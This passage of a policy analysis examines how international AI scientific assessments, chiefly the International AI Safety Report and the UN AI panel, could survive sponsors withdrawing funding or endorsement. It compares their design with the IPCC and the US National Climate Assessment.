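Governments with similar politics may also change their minds together. In August 2024 Pouget and colleagues rated the Network "strong" on robustness because they thought a small group focused on technical work was unlikely to disagree dramatically. Less than a year later, the Network's two best-known members had renamed their institutes, and one had orders to guard against foreign regulation. A more varied group is less likely to change position all at once, but it takes longer to agree.

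### Secretariat, money and terms

An assessment is safer when its staff work for more than one employer. Working Group III of the IPCC still had a support unit in Malaysia after NASA ended the contract for the American one. The Report has a similar backup in Mila, where five of the 13 secretariat members listed in the second Key Update worked. The other eight worked at AISI, which belongs to a British ministry. The UN panel borrows its staff from several UN bodies, so no single manager can abolish its secretariat, but perhaps nobody feels responsible for defending it.

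The argument for a single official home is that it improves the assessment's quality. Pouget and colleagues considered AISI's knowledgeable staff a "significant boon" to the Report and thought the UN would find them hard to replicate. Debre and Dijkstra found that large secretariats survive better, which is another reason not to divide a small team.

Multi-year pledges and reserves help an assessment through a bad budget. France's 2018 pledge to the IPCC covered four years, and reserves paid for nearly half of the IPCC's spending in 2025. Voluntary contributions are still easy to cut, and the European Union's almost disappeared in 2024 although the EU had not left the IPCC. The UN panel has no budget line that a government could cut, but its members cannot count on any particular sum.

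Long pledges somewhat reduce donors' flexibility, and a large reserve gives them an excuse to pay less. But the amounts are modest. The IPCC's 2027 budget is about 10 million Swiss francs ($11.7 million), according to La Nación. That is about a seventh of AISI's annual spending before its latest increase.

Fixed terms protect experts from dismissal. The UN General Assembly's resolution gives governments no way to recall a member of its panel, so the two American members kept their seats after their government voted against the list of members. The volunteers on the National Climate Assessment had no such protection. One drawback of fixed terms is that a member who stops contributing also keeps the seat. Another risk arises when all terms end on the same day, as the UN panel's do, because every seat then opens at once. Fixed terms matter less where the chair is secure. Bengio appoints his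 writers for each edition, and he changed both lead writers between 2025 and 2026 and still published on schedule.

### Who writes and who approves

Because Bengio has the final word on the Report's text, the American refusal to endorse the 2026 edition changed nothing in it. But this arrangement depends heavily on one person, and the UK government's 2024 rules describe the chair's powers in detail without including a procedure for choosing a successor. The UN panel's members elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs from among themselves and decide by majority, so they could replace a leader within weeks. However, they must also compromise with one another, which is why Ressa told governments to treat their first report as a minimum.

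Letting governments approve the text gives them a stake in it. Officials who have gone through a summary line by line cannot easily call it foreign propaganda, and Pouget and colleagues think the negotiation is politically valuable in itself. But the United States left the IPCC after approving its summaries for decades.

Governments that have to agree on the text usually want to agree on the timetable too. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that governments were still considering that October. In all of them, the first of the three main reports would appear in April or May 2028, and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. After six meetings, governments still had not settled this ten-month difference. Those who favour the slower pace regard writing to a political deadline as "politicising" climate science, but the delay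 is a problem for those who need the findings in 2028.

The UN's committee on atomic radiation takes a middle way. The General Assembly appoints its scientists. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the text, and the Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the results. Pouget and colleagues expected this model to work less well for AI, since radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. The UN's AI panel has still ended up close to this model.

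Experts who serve as individuals can stay when their government leaves. Americans remained the largest national group among the IPCC's authors after their government stopped nominating people. Serving as an individual offers less protection to experts whose employer objects, as happened to American federal scientists. Another drawback is that individuals, unlike government nominees, have no duty to report back to their governments.

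### Scope, name and schedule

A broad scope gives more governments a reason to care about an assessment. The UN panel covers jobs, human rights and local languages as well as rogue agents, and 117 states voted to appoint its members. But a broad scope also includes more subjects that somebody dislikes. Kratsios objected to social equity and climate concerns as well as to existential risk. A narrower scope did not keep the American endorsement of the Report either, since the United States left while Bengio was cutting bias and the environment. Each cut also makes the series harder to compare across years.

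A neutral name may help a body whose members disagree. The Network dropped "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK AI Security Institute, in February 2026 it published its reflections on a recent meeting about agreement and open questions in AI evaluation. The meeting suggests the new name at least did no harm, though members may have continued because they found the technical work useful. The White House objected to the subject of the National Climate Assessment even though the assessment had always had a neutral name. Avoiding the word "safety" also makes it harder for a minister to see why the work matters.

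Frequent publication leaves a hostile sponsor less to cancel at once. The National Climate Assessment appears about every four years, so one administration could halt an entire edition before it was written. Bengio's Key Updates and the UN panel's briefs would still give readers something if an annual report were missed. But the American testing centre also published frequently, and it stopped because its own government decided what to release. A fast schedule also demands a lot from volunteers and leaves less time for review and editing.

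### Four bodies compared

The table includes the Network as a possible host and the National Climate Assessment as an example of what a sponsor with full control can do.

| | The Report | UN panel | Network | US National Climate Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summit agreement, British commission | General Assembly resolution | Agreement between governments | Act of Congress |
| Sponsors | Britain; 31 other nominators | The Assembly; voluntary donors | Governments with AI institutes | One national government |
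| Secretariat | AISI and Mila | Borrowed UN staff | Member institutes | Federal staff |
| Funding | British, amount unpublished | Existing UN budget and gifts | Members' own budgets | Federal budget |
| Terms | Writers appointed for each edition | Three years, all ending together | None for individuals | Authors chosen for each edition |
| Control of text | Chair | 40 members, by majority | Member institutes | Federal government |
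| Government approval | No | No | Members are government bodies | Yes |
| Experts as individuals | Writers yes, advisers no | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Scope and name | Advanced AI; "safety" | All non-military AI; "scientific" | Testing methods; "safety" dropped | Climate effects on one country |
| Frequency | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs | Irregular | About every four years |
| Test 1: output | Two full editions, no third announced | First report and a brief | Still publishing in February 2026 | Sixth edition halted |
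| Test 2: scope | Narrowed in 2026 | Unchanged so far | Now about measurement | White House wants to restrict use of one scenario |
| Test 3: control of text | Kept | Kept | Shared between members | Lost by the authors |
| Test 4: use by governments | Documented in Australia | Presented in Geneva and Bridgetown | Hard to see from outside | City planners and judges have used past editions |

The Report does well on the tests despite weak formal protection, possibly because Britain has never tried to stop it. The National Climate Assessment had the strongest legal basis of the four but the worst result, so a legal mandate gives little protection if the sponsor also controls the staff, the money and the text.

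### If Britain stopped hosting the Report

If a new minister reassigned AISI's secretariat staff in the spring, just after an edition had come out, Bengio, the writers and the published editions would be unaffected. The British state owns the copyright, but Bengio and colleagues published under the Open Government Licence, so anyone may copy and adapt the 2026 text, though it is less clear who would keep the report's title.

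The UK government's rules list the tasks that would stop. The time estimates here are rough and assume that Mila's five staff stay and that another government helps.

| Task | Who could take it over | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting writers and advising the chair | Mila's staff | Weeks |
| Collecting comments and coordinating edits | Mila, with new staff | Two to three months |
| Publishing | Mila, on the Report's own website | Weeks |
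| Convening the governments' advisers | Canada or another friendly government | Three to six months |
| Paying the staff | Several governments or foundations | Six months to a year |

Bengio could run a smaller project almost immediately. In 2024 he and his colleagues produced the interim edition in about six months, starting with no staff or procedures, and they now have both. Securing government involvement would be harder. The secretariat forms the Expert Advisory Panel by working closely with the countries concerned, and a foreign ministry will answer a letter from another government sooner than one from a research institute.

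The next edition would probably appear three to six months late, and Bengio could publish a Key Update in the meantime. If Britain withdrew in the autumn instead, when the advisers are reading drafts, the delay would be longer. Finding a permanent new host for the Report would take longer still, and could easily take as long as setting up the UN panel, which needed about fourteen months from the start of negotiations to the appointment of its members.

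Britain's promise of January 2025 to keep providing the secretariat makes a sudden withdrawal embarrassing, but nobody could enforce it.

### If the United States withheld its UN dues

The General Assembly charges the United States 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member. The UN panel has no budget line, so any cut would reach it through the departments that lend it staff. If the UN cut every office by the full 22 percent, a support team of nine would lose two people. But the UN would probably freeze hiring and cancel travel first, and a department head would have to choose between supporting the panel and older duties.

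In-person meetings would stop first, followed by translation, editing and help for the seven working groups. Drafting would continue because the members are paid elsewhere and can meet online, though they may find it harder to settle disagreements that way.

Other governments could pay for a meeting within a few months, as Spain showed when it offered to host the Madrid meeting. Replacing staff would take perhaps half a year, since donors must first agree on who will employ the new staff. The UN General Assembly's resolution also mentions the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI as a source of support. Specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union have their own budgets, so the staff they lend would be safer.

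The United States might prefer to withhold only what it pays for the panel, but without a budget line it would struggle to calculate the amount. Withholding everything would also hurt the peace and security work that Lovelace told the UN to concentrate on.

The UN is slow to take away the Assembly vote of a state that stops paying. If a state with no earlier debts stopped paying in January 2027, it would keep its vote until January 2029, a few weeks before the panel's terms end. A state with older debts would lose its vote sooner. One vote would make little difference to the panel, though, because the United States was outvoted 117 to 2 the last time.

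### If the UN panel's terms end without a vote

Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which specialists spoke of the panel's three-year remit, but the UN General Assembly's resolution is less clear. It sets a three-year term for the members and no end date for the panel. If the Assembly decided nothing during the review of the Global Digital Compact, the panel would still exist on 12 February 2029 but would have no members.

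The annual report, the briefs and the co-chairs' updates to the Assembly would all stop. The Report could continue to cover the most advanced systems. No other body has a mandate to assess AI's effects on human rights or the environment every year, though the OECD or UNESCO could study parts of the subject. Former members could also publish privately, as the dismissed American climate scientists did, but that group's first paper took almost eighteen months.

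A Secretary-General who supported the panel could argue that the 2025 resolution already authorises a new call for candidates. The United States would surely dispute this, and a cautious Secretary-General would ask the Assembly first.

The panel's first members were appointed five and a half months after the resolution, and the preliminary report followed four and a half months later. If the Assembly waited until their terms had ended, a new report could hardly appear before the end of 2029. To avoid a gap, the Secretary-General would have to open the call by about the end of August 2028. The Assembly's eighty-second session, in which the review takes place, ends that September, so the panel's supporters need a decision early in the session. They could ask at the same time for staggered terms, so that half of the members stay on in 2029.

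### Two assessments with separate sponsors

Researchers have proposed several ways to help the assessments survive. In the best-known plan, Pouget and colleagues suggest pairing a slow UN report that governments negotiate with a fast one by independent scientists. The plan grew out of a workshop of the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, called it the beginnings of a solution.

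The Carnegie paper's proposal for separate sponsors has held up well, because a British budget cut cannot stop the UN panel and a hostile Secretary-General cannot stop the Report. However, the current arrangement differs from the proposal. The General Assembly created a yearly report by scientists, so the world has two fast assessments led by independent experts and none negotiated by governments, which can accept or ignore either one.

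Critics can object that this arrangement duplicates work and burdens a small pool of experts. Bengio leads one assessment and co-leads the other, which helps coordination, but his departure would disrupt both. The Report still lacks the permanent home, long-term funding and lasting mandate that the paper called for the scientists' report to have.

One of their ideas would be easy to adopt. The UN could sign a memorandum with the Report's host and formally request the Report each year as evidence for its own panel. This would give the Report a continuing reason to exist that did not come from Britain alone. They also warned against tying the Report so closely to the UN that a dispute there could delay it. A request without a veto or a shared deadline would avoid most of that risk.

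### A merger

Merging the Report into the UN panel would save money and end complaints about duplication. It would also give developing countries a greater say than they have in the British-run project. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the best choice.

The main objection to merging the Report with the UN panel is that opponents would have a single target. A merger before the Assembly's review would make the whole effort depend on a vote that may never take place. The UN panel already covers seven fields, so advanced AI would compete with the other six for space. The Global Partnership on AI kept its name and its experts when it joined the OECD's work, but it lost its separate programme. The Report's scientists could expect something similar.

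### A fund with several donors

Several governments and foundations could pay for the Report's secretariat through a common fund, with pledges over three or four years and a limit on each donor's share. The United States supplied 45 percent of contributions to the IPCC in 2016 and nothing in 2017. A 25 percent limit would have made that loss much smaller.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already has some experience with shared funding. According to the institute, the Alignment Project, a research programme with a coalition of partners, had raised its total funding to £27 million by February 2026. Research grants are probably easier to fund than a secretariat, because donors can point to the resulting discoveries.

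A limit on contributions also means turning money away when few others are paying, and most of the IPCC's member governments pay nothing in a typical year. If AI companies could contribute, readers would doubt the Report's findings about those companies' products. Even with a fund, the Report would still need a host to hire the staff and a small board to manage the money.

### Another host

Pouget and colleagues judged possible hosts by competence, independence, robustness against political disputes and global inclusiveness. They rated the OECD strong on competence and mixed on everything else. They rated the International Science Council strong on independence and inclusiveness, but were unsure of its competence and noted that it often receives money project by project.

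The OECD looks less suitable now than it did in 2024. It generally decides by consensus among its 38 members, and one of them, the United States, refused to endorse the Report and could obstruct its move to the OECD or demand changes afterwards. American officials supported the OECD's AI principles in Trump's first term, though, and they might accept a narrower technical report there.

A university or research institute could act faster, because it needs no vote by governments. Mila already employs about a third of the secretariat, but it lacks diplomatic weight, and critics could say it is too close to Bengio. A university host would also depend on grants that end after a few years.

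The most practical step for the next edition is probably a written commitment from Canada to support Mila's part of the secretariat, alongside Britain's existing promise. This would give the Report funding from two governments without requiring a new institution. Because Canada and Britain are close allies that often take similar positions, a third sponsor from another region, perhaps India or Singapore, would add more security than extra money from either of them.

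### What a few survivors can prove

This reasoning relies on a handful of cases. The Report and the UN panel are only a few years old, and assessments that closed early leave few documents behind. The features also occur together. The UN panel has a resolution, individual members and a broad scope, so its survival does not show which of these protected it. The sponsors' intentions are an even bigger problem, because they could explain the difference in outcomes regardless of design. Trump's administration wanted to stop the national climate report, while no British government has wanted to stop Bengio's.

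The small-sample objection is right about patterns such as the value of a broad scope or a neutral name, where the cases support different conclusions. It is weaker against facts about who has the power to do what. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, and the Report's writers do not work for the British government. These facts limit what one sponsor can do, even if the sample is small.

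### Surviving by becoming harmless

An assessment can also survive because it offends nobody. Its authors might drop awkward subjects, soften their wording and publish on time every year while governments praise it. Such an assessment would easily pass three of the four tests of continuity, and would pass the fourth too if a favourable web page counted as use. Some changes to the Report look a little like this, such as the shorter list of risks and the more prominent statement that it endorses no policy.

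There is better evidence that the Report still matters. In the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said that its division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. The discussion also covered SB 53, a California law whose public reporting rules draw partly on the Report. The remarks are anonymous, and the Californian and Chinese rules might have looked much the same without the Report, but a text that lawmakers borrow from has some practical use.

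Sponsors' discomfort with an assessment is another useful sign. Ireland's adviser complained about the interim edition, and the United States refused to endorse the second full one. The UN panel has not yet published much that its supporters would dislike. Its planned brief on existing AI governance instruments may change that, and many of the governments that drew up those instruments will help decide whether the panel continues.
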